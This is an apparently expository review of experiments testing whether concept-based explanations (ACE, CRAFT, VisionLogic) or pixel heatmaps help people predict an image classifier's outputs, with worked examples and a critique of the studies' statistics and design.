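The reported effect sizes are also odd. Colin and colleagues give an η² (the share of the total variation that the conditions account for) of 0.089 in the husky task, but an *F* of 9.19 with 242 people would imply about 0.22 if each person contributed one score. Perhaps the analysis treated the three sessions as separate measurements, which would add variation within each person to the total.

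Both tests assume that scores within each group follow a bell curve and that scores vary by about the same amount in every group. These assumptions fail when people do very well. If most of a group scores 95% or 100%, the scores bunch near the maximum with a tail of lower scores, and the spread shrinks. Geng and colleagues saw this in a task about otters and beavers, where the baseline group averaged 89%. All five groups failed a test for normality, and their standard deviations ranged from 3 to 17 points.

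The unequal spread is probably the more serious problem, since the average of 20 or 30 scores is roughly normally distributed even if the individual scores are skewed. Tukey's test uses one pooled estimate of the spread for every comparison. That estimate is too small for a pair of widely spread groups, which produces false positives, and too large for a pair of tightly bunched groups, which hides real differences.

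Geng and colleagues switched to tests based on ranks, replacing ANOVA with the Kruskal-Wallis test. This test ranks all the participants from lowest to highest accuracy, ignoring their conditions, and checks whether some conditions have a higher average rank than chance would explain. Dunn's test then compares pairs of conditions using the same ranks. To account for the number of comparisons, Geng and colleagues multiplied each p-value by ten, the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction). They changed tests after seeing the data, in a comparison that included their own method, but the checks they published justify the change.

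Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. A person who scores 100% instead of 95% moves up by the number of people in between, which near the ceiling may be half the sample or nobody. A significant result means that the conditions' scores are distributed differently, but not necessarily that their averages differ. Utility, however, is a ratio of averages. A method can therefore have the higher Utility and the lower average rank, for instance if a few of its participants scored far above the baseline and the rest scored slightly below it.

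None of these tests can show that an explanation is useless, because a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few participants. Baer et al. paired each ordinary test with a non-inferiority test, which can rule out a drop in accuracy larger than a chosen margin, in their case ten points. This let them conclude that reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% did no meaningful further harm (p = .001), but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Colin et al. and Geng et al. report only tests for a difference, so a moderate benefit may still exist where they found no significant difference.

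### Scoring against the best possible performance

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a more general way to score explanations, based on how much they improve decisions on a specified task. They consider the ability to predict a model's output one of the measures too weakly tied to the purpose of explanations. Their upper reference point is the expected score of an ideal agent that sees each input and knows how inputs relate to correct answers. The lower one is the same agent's expected score when it sees only the decisions people make unaided. The difference between these scores is the most that help could add to what people already know, and they compare the measured benefit with this difference.

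They do not apply this to forward simulation with people, but the result is easy to work out. The image fully determines the correct answer, *f*(*x*), so the ideal agent is always right and the upper reference point is 100%. If the baseline group's guesses of either class are right more often than wrong, an agent that sees only those guesses can do no better than copy them, so the lower reference point is the baseline accuracy. The benefit as a share of the distance between the two reference points is (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline), which is the gap-closed formula again.

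The framework gives that formula a firmer basis but does not improve on it for these experiments. The ideal agent already knows the relationship between images and outputs, which is what participants are trying to learn. A more informative upper limit would be the best performance anyone could reach after studying 15 images with explanations, but the framework does not provide that limit.

Guo and colleagues' practical advice still applies. They recommend first testing a sample of people without explanations to see whether there is much left to gain. In their reanalysis of two earlier studies, explanations changed accuracy by at most two points when people judged the sentiment of product reviews, a task where the explanations offered almost nothing that people had not already picked up. When people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, which they did badly without help, heatmaps added ten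 points. Heatmaps that highlighted random words added seven, which shows why these experiments need a control condition. A pilot of the otter and beaver task without explanations would have shown the 89% baseline, which limits Utility to 1.12.

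## How the concept explanations shown to participants are made

Colin and colleagues designed their protocol to work with any kind of explanation, so testing concepts only requires changing what participants see beside each training image. Researchers have used it to test three concept extraction methods. ACE and CRAFT search for patterns that recur across many images of a class. VisionLogic starts from individual numbers inside the network and searches for the part of an image that produces each one.

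All three divide the classifier *f* into two stages. The first stage, *g*, turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations at some layer of the network. The second, *h*, turns the activations into a score for each class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) separates explaining such a classifier into two tasks, finding meaningful patterns in the activations and measuring how much each pattern matters to the output. A method can do well at one task and badly at the other.

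### ACE: clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, the oldest of the three methods. ACE takes 50 images of a class and divides each into segments, which are irregular patches of similar colour. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, so that the segments range from whole objects to small areas of texture. This produces 145 segments per image and 7,250 for the class.

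The network accepts only images of a fixed size, so ACE enlarges each segment and fills the space around it with grey. It then computes the segments' activations and uses them to group the segments into 25 clusters, assigning each segment to the nearest cluster centre. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre. It also drops clusters that are too small or that come from too few images, such as a cluster of grass segments from a single photograph of a police van, and treats each remaining cluster as a concept. At most 1,000 of the original 7,250 segments (14%) remain.

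ACE ranks the concepts with TCAV, a score that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had developed for concepts that people define themselves. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a researcher collects some pictures of stripes and some random pictures, then trains a simple linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, *v*, leads towards activations that are more typical of stripes. For each zebra image *x*, the researcher calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the zebra score:

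*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*g*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *h* here means the zebra score alone and ∇*h* is its gradient. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. ACE does the same calculation with its own segments in place of the hand-picked pictures.

TCAV measures how often a concept raises the class score, not by how much. A concept that raises the "wolf" score slightly in every wolf photograph gets 100%, while one that raises it a lot in four photographs out of five gets 80%. Kim and colleagues also warn that even a random collection of images will produce a direction *v*, which is meaningless. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and reject any concept whose scores don't differ consistently from 50%.

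The result is a ranked list of concepts for the class, each illustrated by a few segments. For "police van", the top concepts include the tyre and the police logo. For "basketball", the players' jerseys rank above the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training images they checked. Someone trying to predict the classifier would want to know about this shortcut. But the list is a global explanation, so a person who sees it beside a photograph has to work out which of the concepts the photograph contains.

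### Where ACE can mislead

A segment of snow on a grey background is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the activations it produces may partly reflect the grey or the segment's jagged outline. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that such fill colours are often not neutral, and that enlarging the segments discards their original scale. A distant snowfield and a close-up of a white coat could then look much the same.

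Grobrügge and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, reported that 41 participants found 46% of ACE's concepts recognisable, against 67% for the new method. Ghorbani and colleagues had reported a much better result for ACE, with about 30 people correctly picking the odd one out of six images 99% of the time. Some of the gap may come from which concepts people saw. Grobrügge and colleagues used concepts from the ten highest-ranked in each class. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes produces incoherent concepts, though never among the top five in the 100 classes they examined. ACE also produces near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea in one class, all with similarly high scores.

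The evidence on concept importance is also mixed. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing the top five concepts from images made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues started from a blank image instead, added concepts in order of importance, and found that ACE's performance was close to random.

The list also depends on settings that don't affect the classifier's behaviour. Early layers are better at grouping segments by colour and texture, and later layers by object. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 and chose a late one. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses a different layer and 10 clusters instead of 25 by default, and lets the user change both. Snow might be its own concept under some settings and share a cluster with white sky under others.

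### CRAFT: splitting activations into parts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed *CRAFT* to fix several of these problems. It did well in the meta-predictor protocol, but all four researchers who designed that protocol also worked on CRAFT.

CRAFT starts with images that the classifier assigned to a class, correctly or not. For "wolf", these would include huskies on snow. ACE, as Ghorbani and colleagues ran it, starts with images whose true label is the class. That would leave out the huskies, whose photographs show the snow rule most clearly.

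CRAFT then takes random rectangular crops and enlarges them to the network's input size. Rectangular crops leave no gaps to fill with grey, and modern networks are usually trained on similar crops. However, enlarging the crops still loses their original scale.

The next step is a factorisation. CRAFT puts the activations of all the crops into a matrix *A*, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

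*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ, with no negative numbers in *U* or *W*.

Each column of *W* is a concept, meaning a pattern of activations. Each row of *U* gives how much of each concept is in one crop. A numerical search chooses *U* and *W* to minimise the sum of squared differences between *A* and *UW*ᵀ. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and CRAFT has found two concepts, snow = (2, 1, 0) and fur = (0, 1, 2). Three crops might look like this:

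| Crop | Activations (row of *A*) | Amount of snow | Amount of fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ground | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Dog's coat | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Dog on snow | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are the matrix *U*. The third crop contains one unit of each concept, because (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). ACE would have to put this crop in a single cluster, so it would leave out either the snow or the fur.

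The factorisation allows no negative numbers, so it can only add concepts together. With negative numbers, it might represent a photograph as a lot of "winter forest" minus some "tree", which is hard to illustrate with example crops. The rule suits layers whose activations are never negative, such as the very common kind that replaces negative values with zero.

Now suppose that *h* multiplies the three activations by the weights (1, 0, −0.5) and adds up the results, and that a positive sum means "wolf". For the dog on snow, the sum is

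1 × 2 + 0 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1,

so the output is "wolf". Removing snow leaves (0, 1, 2), the sum falls to −1, and the output flips to "husky". Removing fur instead leaves (2, 1, 0) and a sum of 2, which is still "wolf". The snow is responsible for this output, and the fur counts against it.

### Ranking concepts by total Sobol index

To measure the importance of concepts, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each one in an image by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs *h* on them. It repeats this many times with new random numbers. If the output changes a lot when the amount of snow changes, snow is important.

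The total Sobol index turns this into a number. Write *Y* for the output of *h*, and *M*ᵢ for the random number that multiplies concept *i*. The index is

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all the *M*s except *M*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*).

The numerator is the average variance when only concept *i* changes, and the denominator is the variance when all the concepts change.

For the dog on snow, a full unit of snow adds 2 to the sum and a full unit of fur subtracts 1, so *Y* = 2*M*(snow) − *M*(fur). A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The variance of *Y* is therefore 4/12 + 1/12 = 5/12. With fur fixed, the variance is 4/12, so snow has an index of 4/5, or 0.8. The same calculation gives fur an index of 0.2.

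In a real network, the effect of one concept may depend on another. For example, snow might matter only when the picture contains an animal. A joint effect like this counts toward the total index of both concepts, so the indices for an image can add up to more than 1.

Fel and colleagues prefer this measure to TCAV because TCAV relies on gradients, which are noisy in neural networks. They tested both on 100,000 ImageNet images by deleting concepts from the activations, or adding them, in order of importance. The Sobol ranking better identified the concepts that *h* uses, since the class score fell faster when concepts were deleted in that order and rose faster when they were added.

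However, a Sobol index measures variance, so it does not show whether a concept counts towards a class or against it. Fur's index would still be 0.2 if fur counted towards "wolf" instead of against it. Participants who see a list ranked by Sobol index therefore have to work out which class each concept counts towards. TCAV scores show the direction of a concept's effect but not its size. In the example, using each concept's own pattern as the direction *v*, snow would score 100% and fur 0%. These scores show that fur does not favour "wolf", but they would be the same if snow's effect were a hundred times smaller.

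An importance score is also the only way to tell whether the classifier uses a concept that people can recognise. Suppose CRAFT also finds a tree concept with the pattern (0, 3, 0). Because *h* gives the middle activation a weight of zero, adding any amount of this concept leaves the output unchanged, so its Sobol index is 0. CRAFT's concepts for "chain saw" include the engine and the blade, but also a human head, jeans and vegetation. The classifier could be using any of the last three as a shortcut, since people using chain saws often wear jeans and stand among trees, but these concepts could also have almost no effect on its output.

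### Different concepts from the same activations

A factorisation can fit the data perfectly and still not be the only one that does. Suppose that every crop contains both snow and fur, in different proportions:

- (4, 3, 2), which is two units of snow and one of fur
- (2, 3, 4), which is one unit of snow and two of fur
- (2, 2, 2), which is one unit of each

Snow and fur reproduce these crops exactly, but so do the patterns (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) themselves, because a third of each adds up to (2, 2, 2). If these patterns are the concepts, a unit of the first adds 3 to the sum and a unit of the second adds nothing, so CRAFT would report that a mostly snowy mixture decides the output and a mostly furry mixture is irrelevant. With the original pair, it would report that snow matters most and fur matters somewhat, even though the classifier and its activations are identical in both cases.

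Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may not be unique, but find it somewhat reassuring that their tests of deleting and adding concepts varied little between runs. This is only partly reassuring, because two different sets of concepts could produce similar curves in those tests. Crops of plain ground or plain coat make the two concepts much easier to separate, so a varied set of images helps.

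CRAFT also requires the user to choose an initial layer, but lets them revise that choice for individual concepts. A network's later layers represent images of the same class more alike, so distinct concepts blend together. If the user judges a concept to be muddled, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested whether these sub-concepts were more coherent by asking 73 volunteers to spot the intruder among five crops. Laypeople's accuracy rose from 61% to 67% (p = .043). Machine learning experts' accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, which was not a significant difference.

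### Concept heatmaps, and CRAFT without them

For each class, CRAFT illustrates a concept with the crops that contain the most of it. The full version adds a local explanation, which is a separate heatmap for each concept laid over the photograph the participant is studying. For the husky in the snowy yard, CRAFT's snow heatmap would highlight the ground, as an ordinary heatmap might, but it would come with crops of snow from other photographs.

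To draw the heatmap, CRAFT must calculate how the amount of snow depends on each pixel. The amount comes from a numerical search, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. CRAFT instead uses implicit differentiation, which takes the conditions that any solution of the search must satisfy and works out how the solution would shift if the activations changed slightly. It can then pass the result back through the network to the pixels with a standard heatmap method such as Grad-CAM. A slower alternative is to hide parts of the image one at a time and repeat the search.

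Fel and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. A ResNet50 network labelled the photograph "shovel". CRAFT identified two concepts that influenced this label and marked where each appeared in the image. The researchers named the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", and suggested that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow from their driveways.

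People named the concepts in that story by looking at image crops. Fel and colleagues admit that some concepts are hard to name and that this leaves room for confirmation bias.

A concept heatmap also shows where a concept is but not how it affected the output. In the worked example, the fur heatmap would highlight the dog, even though the fur made "wolf" less likely.

The concepts-only version, CRAFTCO, leaves out the heatmaps. Participants see the crops for the class but must find the concepts in each photograph themselves. Fel and colleagues included this version to allow a fair comparison with ACE, which has no heatmaps either. Comparing it with the full version also gives some idea of how much the heatmaps contribute, since both use the same concepts.

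### VisionLogic: blurring the image to find a feature

Geng and colleagues argue that ACE and CRAFT can find a pattern associated with a class without checking which part of an image the network is responding to. Their method, VisionLogic, does not search for new patterns. It uses the features in the network's last layer as they are. At that point, the score for each class *k* is a weighted sum,

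*F*ₖ = *b*ₖ + Σⱼ *W*ₖⱼ*z*ⱼ,

where *z*ⱼ is the activation of feature *j*, *W*ₖⱼ is its weight for that class, and *b*ₖ is a constant.

To explain why a photograph was classified as "wolf", VisionLogic sorts the features by how much each one adds to the wolf score. It starts from the constants and adds the features back one at a time, updating the scores of all the classes, until "wolf" has the highest score. The features added by then are the explanation. In the earlier example, the three activations contribute 2, 0 and −1 to the sum. The first is enough to make the sum positive, so VisionLogic would stop there. In practice, the median explanation contains one of the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50, and three of the 768 in ViT-B/16, a transformer.

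Such a short list is easy to study, but it leaves out most of the evidence against the output, because features that lower the score are ranked last. In the example, a participant would never learn that fur counts towards "husky", which matters when a photograph has only a little snow. With 0.4 units of snow and one unit of fur, the sum is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the output is "husky" even though the picture contains snow.

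VisionLogic next sets a threshold for when a feature counts as on. For each class, the threshold is the feature's lowest activation among the training images in which VisionLogic selected it, or the highest if the feature's activations are negative. If VisionLogic selected a feature in three wolf photographs, with activations of 1.5, 2 and 3, the threshold would be 1.5. One unusual photograph can therefore make the threshold low, and a feature can be on in many images without contributing much to the explanations. In one class of the transformer, a feature was on in 78% of the images, but VisionLogic selected it in only 10%.

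The last step finds a region of the photograph to show for each selected feature:

1. VisionLogic makes a heatmap of the pixels that influence the feature, and draws boxes around the brightest areas.
2. It blurs everything inside the boxes and recalculates the feature's activation.
3. If the activation has crossed the threshold, so that the feature is now off, it accepts the boxes.
4. If the feature is still on, it includes dimmer areas of the heatmap and tries again, and if that fails it starts over with a second kind of heatmap.

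On 100 images per network, this search succeeded for 274 of 276 features in the transformer and 116 of 129 in the ResNet-50. If no region passes, VisionLogic shows no region for that feature.

### What the blur test can and cannot establish

Switching a feature off need not change the classifier's output. Suppose the first activation in the example is 2 and its threshold is 1.5. If blurring lowers it to 1.4 and leaves the others unchanged, the feature is off and VisionLogic accepts the region. But the sum is now 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, so the classifier would still output "wolf".

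The test is also fairly easy to pass. Geng and colleagues compared their guided search with one that placed boxes of about the same area at random. In the ResNet-50, the guided search switched off 90% of the 129 features, while random boxes switched off 105 of them, or 81%. The guided boxes were smaller, with a median of 46% of the image against 61%, so the heatmaps help. But a box that covers nearly half of a photograph could easily contain both the dog and the snow, and a participant would have to compare several photographs to tell whether the dog or the snow mattered.

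Blurring removes fine detail, such as the texture of fur, but keeps broad areas of colour, such as white snow. A feature that responds to whiteness could therefore stay on when the right region is blurred, and the search would then move on to a larger region. Blurring can also create unnatural patches that switch a feature off by themselves. Geng and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

Even a well-placed box may not correspond to just one concept. Geng and colleagues found one feature that responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular, and another that picked out a squirrel's tail and its paws in the same photograph. This fits Fel and colleagues' observation that concepts blend together in late layers. CRAFT can go back to an earlier layer to separate them, but VisionLogic always uses the last layer.

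In the human experiment, the explanation beside each training photograph was an image with boxes around the accepted regions. VisionLogic can also highlight the foreground object inside each box, but Geng and colleagues left that out. To learn the snow rule, a participant would have to notice that the boxes repeatedly marked snow.

Geng and colleagues also used boxes to present ACE and CRAFT, so that differences in display would not affect the comparison. This is a sensible control, but the boxes replace the heatmaps that distinguish full CRAFT from its concepts-only version. The CRAFT explanations in their experiment therefore differed from those Fel and colleagues had tested, and a difference between the two studies' results could come from the display as well as the concepts.

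## Concepts against pixel attributions in bias detection and leaf classification

Fel and colleagues added three conditions to the meta-predictor experiment: ACE, full CRAFT with its concept heatmaps, and concepts-only CRAFT. They followed the procedure of Colin and colleagues and compared the results with the 2022 scores of six pixel attribution methods. None of the three concept conditions beat the baseline on the fox task, so the evidence for concepts comes from the husky and leaf tasks.

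The table combines the two studies. Accuracy is the mean over the three test sessions, and each p-value comes from a Tukey test against the baseline ("n.s." means not significant).

| Explanation | Husky accuracy | Husky Utility | Husky p | Leaf accuracy | Leaf Utility | Leaf p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 61.6% | 1.00 | | 75.2% | 1.00 | |
| Control picture | 58.6% | 0.95 | n.s. | 76.7% | 1.02 | n.s. |
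| Saliency | 65.6% | 1.06 | n.s. | 84.8% | 1.13 | .004 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 1.06 | n.s. | 79.6% | 1.05 | n.s. |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 1.15 | n.s. | 83.4% | 1.11 | .03 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 1.20 | .034 | 85.0% | 1.13 | .007 |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 1.22 | .01 | 82.6% | 1.10 | n.s. |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 1.34 | < .001 | 82.6% | 1.10 | n.s. |
| ACE | 71.0% | 1.15 | no test | 78.6% | 1.05 | no test |
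| Concepts-only CRAFT | 84.8% | 1.38 | no test | 84.6% | 1.12 | no test |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 1.53 | no test | 86.1% | 1.15 | no test |

CRAFT has the highest score on both tasks, as its developers point out, but the table doesn't show that concepts in general beat heatmaps. ACE did no better than Integrated Gradients on the huskies, and its average accuracy on the leaves was lower than every heatmap method's. Concepts-only CRAFT came second on the huskies but slightly behind SmoothGrad and Saliency on the leaves.

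### Which differences are larger than the noise

Fel and colleagues write in their abstract that CRAFT "significantly improves on two of the three test scenarios", but they report no significance test for any concept condition in the paper or its supplement. Fel reprints the results in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), without adding a test.

The supplement lists the group sizes. For the huskies, 32 people saw CRAFT, 22 saw concepts-only CRAFT and 22 saw ACE. For the leaves, the groups had 32, 31 and 24 people, in the same order. The husky groups add up to 76, but the supplement gives a total of 84. The total is probably wrong, because ACE's three session scores correspond exactly to 106, 110 and 112 correct answers out of the 154 that 22 people would give.

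With the group sizes, it is possible to estimate how precise the comparisons are. The *F* that Colin and colleagues published for each task depends on the differences between group means, which are public, and on how much people within a group differ, which is not. Solving for the second gives the missing standard deviation. On the leaves, *F* was 4.29 and the variance of the eight group means is 13.5, so with 30 people per group the standard deviation of individual scores is about

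√(30 × 13.5 / 4.29) = 9.7 points.

The same calculation gives 14.2 points for the huskies. The main differences are listed below, with approximate 95% confidence intervals that assume the concept groups varied as much as the 2022 groups. The best heatmap method is Grad-CAM for huskies and SmoothGrad for leaves.

| Difference in accuracy, in points | Huskies | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT minus best heatmap method | +12.0 (5 to 19) | +1.1 (−4 to 6) |
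| Concepts-only CRAFT minus best heatmap method | +2.4 (−5 to 10) | −0.4 (−5 to 4) |
| ACE minus best heatmap method | −11.5 (−19 to −4) | −6.4 (−12 to −1) |
| CRAFT minus concepts-only CRAFT | +9.6 (2 to 17) | +1.5 (−3 to 6) |
| Concepts-only CRAFT minus ACE | +13.9 (5 to 22) | +6.0 (1 to 11) |

These intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. A Tukey test on all eleven conditions would widen them by about two-thirds. On the husky task, CRAFT's lead over Grad-CAM and concepts-only CRAFT's lead over ACE would then be borderline, and no other difference in the table would be significant. The husky intervals would also be about a third wider if people varied as much as in the later study by Geng and colleagues.

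The comparisons with the baseline are less doubtful. Both versions of CRAFT beat it by at least nine points and nearly four standard errors on each task, so the missing tests would very likely have been significant. ACE's gains of nine points on the huskies and three on the leaves might not have been significant.

### Why different heatmaps did well on the two tasks

The six heatmap methods differ in how they decide that a pixel matters:

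- Saliency uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly.
- Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero image to the real one.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients from 80 copies of the image, each with different random noise added.
- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, a tenth of the image's size, and records how far the class score falls.
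- Grad-CAM uses the activations and gradients in the network's last convolutional layer. That layer's grid is much coarser than the image, so the enlarged heatmap consists of smooth blobs.

Saliency had the lowest score of the six methods on the huskies and one of the two highest on the leaves. In an appendix, Colin and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on the size of the feature the classifier uses. The husky classifier relies on the background, which is large. Gradients can change abruptly from one pixel to the next, so Saliency tends to break a large region into specks, and a viewer can't easily tell whether the classifier is using the whole background or several small details. Grad-CAM and Occlusion mark the background as a solid area. SmoothGrad, which removes many of the specks by averaging, also did well.

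The leaf classifier seems to rely on the leaf's veins or edge. Saliency can trace these fine features, while the coarser methods can only highlight a larger region that contains them.

The husky half of this explanation is well supported, because participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were 17 points more accurate than those who saw Saliency heatmaps. The leaf half rests on a difference of two points, which could easily be noise. Colin and colleagues also suggest that people needed more time to find the fine features with coarse heatmaps, but after the first five leaves the Grad-CAM group was at 82% and the Saliency group at 83%, and the Grad-CAM group hardly improved afterwards. A simpler account fits the data about as well, namely that speckled heatmaps are a serious handicap when the feature is a background, and that most kinds of heatmap work about equally well on leaves.

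Study time does not explain Grad-CAM's success with the huskies either. Participants who used Grad-CAM took 169 seconds on average, compared with 208 to 221 seconds for the other five methods. They were also the fastest on the leaves, where their scores were middling.

SmoothGrad was the only method to beat the baseline significantly on both tasks, so Colin and colleagues call it the most useful of the six. Grad-CAM has the higher average Utility over the two tasks, so it is still the better choice for someone who expects to look for a background shortcut.

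### Why snow suits a concept explanation

After studying CRAFT's explanations for five husky and wolf photographs, people correctly predicted 91% of the classifier's outputs, a higher share than the Grad-CAM group reached in any session. After ten photographs, they predicted 97.3% correctly, making about six mistakes in 224 answers.

The snow rule is unusually easy to convey with example crops. Snow covers a large area, has an everyday name, and appears in some photographs but not others, so a participant only has to notice it and learn which class it goes with. Several crops of snow from different photographs have little in common except the snow, so a person who sees them can remember the whole explanation as one word and apply it when the crops are no longer shown.

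A heatmap that highlights the ground leaves participants more to work out, because the classifier could be responding to snow, to anything bright, or to whatever is at the bottom of the frame. Participants can rule out wrong guesses by comparing the highlighted areas across photographs, and many in the Grad-CAM group evidently did, since the group averaged 82.5%. In this task, though, the highlighted location nearly identifies the feature, because the background often contains little besides snow or grass.

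This makes the husky task a favourable test for both kinds of explanation. In his thesis, Fel says heatmaps are sufficient for finding biases in simpler settings. He also gives an example of a shortcut that is harder to name, from a network trained to recognise railway signals. The network mostly relied on the light itself for red and orange signals, but for white signals the most important concept CRAFT found seemed to be a distortion along the image borders. Fel had already suspected from heatmaps that the network was using the edge of the frame, and he took CRAFT's image crops as confirmation.

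No participants tried to predict that network's output, so the example doesn't show whether lay people would have understood the crops. Someone who doesn't know how the pictures were processed might see only a strip of blurred background. Snow is easier to recognize, so a result based on it may overstate how much concepts help with other shortcuts.

### What the heatmaps add to the concepts

The three best husky conditions were Grad-CAM, concepts-only CRAFT and full CRAFT. Grad-CAM shows only which image regions the classifier relied on, and concepts-only CRAFT shows only which concepts it relied on. They gave almost the same accuracy, 82.5% and 84.8% respectively. Full CRAFT, which shows both regions and concepts, gave 94.5%.

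Adding concept heatmaps to the crops cut wrong answers by almost two-thirds, from 15.2% to 5.5% of all answers. The gap between the two versions of CRAFT was eight percentage points in the first session and ten in each of the other two, so people without the heatmaps did not catch up as they saw more photographs.

A plausible reason is that participants without heatmaps have to find each concept in the photograph before they can learn how it affects the prediction. Suppose the list for "wolf" includes snow, fur and tree trunks, and the photograph contains all three. A heatmap for each concept shows participants where it is, and if the snow heatmap is strong in every photograph labelled "wolf" and absent from the others, they can easily see that the classifier relies on snow. Without heatmaps, they may wrongly conclude that it relies on the tree trunks.

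The CRAFT heatmaps that Fel and colleagues illustrate use Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method on this task, so the score of 1.53 is for concepts combined with pixel attribution. The headline comparison with Grad-CAM's 1.34 therefore tests whether concepts add something to a heatmap, and on the huskies they probably do. Comparing concepts-only CRAFT with Grad-CAM tests concepts against heatmaps directly, but the difference there is 2.4 points, too small to tell which is better.

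Even the first conclusion has a gap. Full CRAFT shows participants more than Grad-CAM does, including several heatmaps instead of one, and no group saw an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap next to the concept crops. Without that condition, we cannot tell whether CRAFT's elaborate method of computing a separate heatmap for each concept is needed, or whether any decent heatmap would have helped participants as much.

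The comparison between concepts-only CRAFT and ACE is cleaner, because neither includes heatmaps. Accuracy was 14 points higher with concepts-only CRAFT on the huskies and six points higher on the leaves. The two methods differ in how they cut up images, group the pieces and rank the results, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Fel and colleagues also prepared the explanations for both methods, and they had an interest in one of them. Still, the results show that the choice of concept extraction method can matter more than the choice between concepts and heatmaps. On the huskies, concepts-only CRAFT raised accuracy by two points over Grad-CAM, compared with 14 over ACE.

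### The near tie on the leaves

On the leaves, participants shown CRAFT explanations averaged 86.1% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for SmoothGrad and 84.8% for Saliency. CRAFT's 1.1-point lead over SmoothGrad is about a quarter of a question per person on the 21-question test. The approximate confidence interval for this difference runs from four points worse than SmoothGrad to six points better.

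The ranking also changed from session to session. CRAFT led after five leaves, Saliency after ten and concepts-only CRAFT after 15:

| Leaf accuracy | After 5 images | After 10 images | After 15 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Saliency | 83.2% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.0% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| ACE | 79.8% | 73.8% | 82.1% |
| Concepts-only CRAFT | 78.8% | 85.5% | 89.4% |
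| CRAFT | 86.2% | 86.6% | 85.5% |

The final gap between the two versions of CRAFT is only four points, and each session has just seven questions. The concepts-only row is therefore weak evidence that people start slowly because they have to find the concepts themselves and end up understanding them better. Saliency's group dropped by six points between the second and third sessions, although its members are very unlikely to have understood the classifier less after more training.

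CRAFT helped people less here, even after allowing for the higher baseline. People who saw its explanations made 44% fewer errors than the baseline group, compared with 86% fewer on the huskies.

The likely reason is the kind of feature involved. Every leaf has veins and an edge, so a participant who learns that the classifier uses veins still can't predict its answer. The participant needs to know how the veins differ between the two families, and most people have no word for that difference. Crops should be useful here because they can show a pattern that nobody can name, but a heatmap over a cleared leaf shows the pattern too. The slide contains only the leaf, and someone who knows which part to examine can see the veins directly, which may be why heatmaps did as well as concepts.

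Concept heatmaps added only 1.5 points on this task, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of several points. If the heatmaps were drawn with Grad-CAM, Colin and colleagues' suggestion about coarse heatmaps would explain the small gain, because a blob over half a leaf barely shows which veins to compare.

Leaf classification is hard for non-experts, but three of the six heatmap methods still raised accuracy significantly, by eight to ten points. CRAFT raised it by eleven. These results don't fit well with Fel's statement in his thesis that heatmaps turned out to be of little use to real users and ineffective in complex scenarios, which is part of his motivation for moving to concepts.

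### The reused baseline

Every baseline, control and heatmap score in the CRAFT study matches the 2022 figure to the last decimal place. Apart from the discrepancy in the husky total, the supplement lists all the new recruits under the three concept conditions. Fel and colleagues evidently compared their participants with people from the earlier study instead of running a new baseline group.

The protocol permits this, but it means participants were not randomly assigned to concepts or heatmaps. If the later recruits were more attentive or better at this kind of task, all three concept methods would score higher for that reason.

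In 2022, Colin and colleagues gave priority to workers who had Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification, or who had completed 10,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%. The CRAFT study required 5,000 completed tasks and the same approval rate, and kept the same pay, session length and three screening stages. If experience on the site helps, the difference in recruitment would have put the concept methods at a slight disadvantage.

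Uneven screening could also have biased the husky results, since the CRAFT group ended up larger than the other two. Fel and colleagues do not say how many people started in each condition. If the groups started at equal size, the checks removed more people from the ACE and concepts-only groups, and CRAFT's measured lead over them would be an underestimate.

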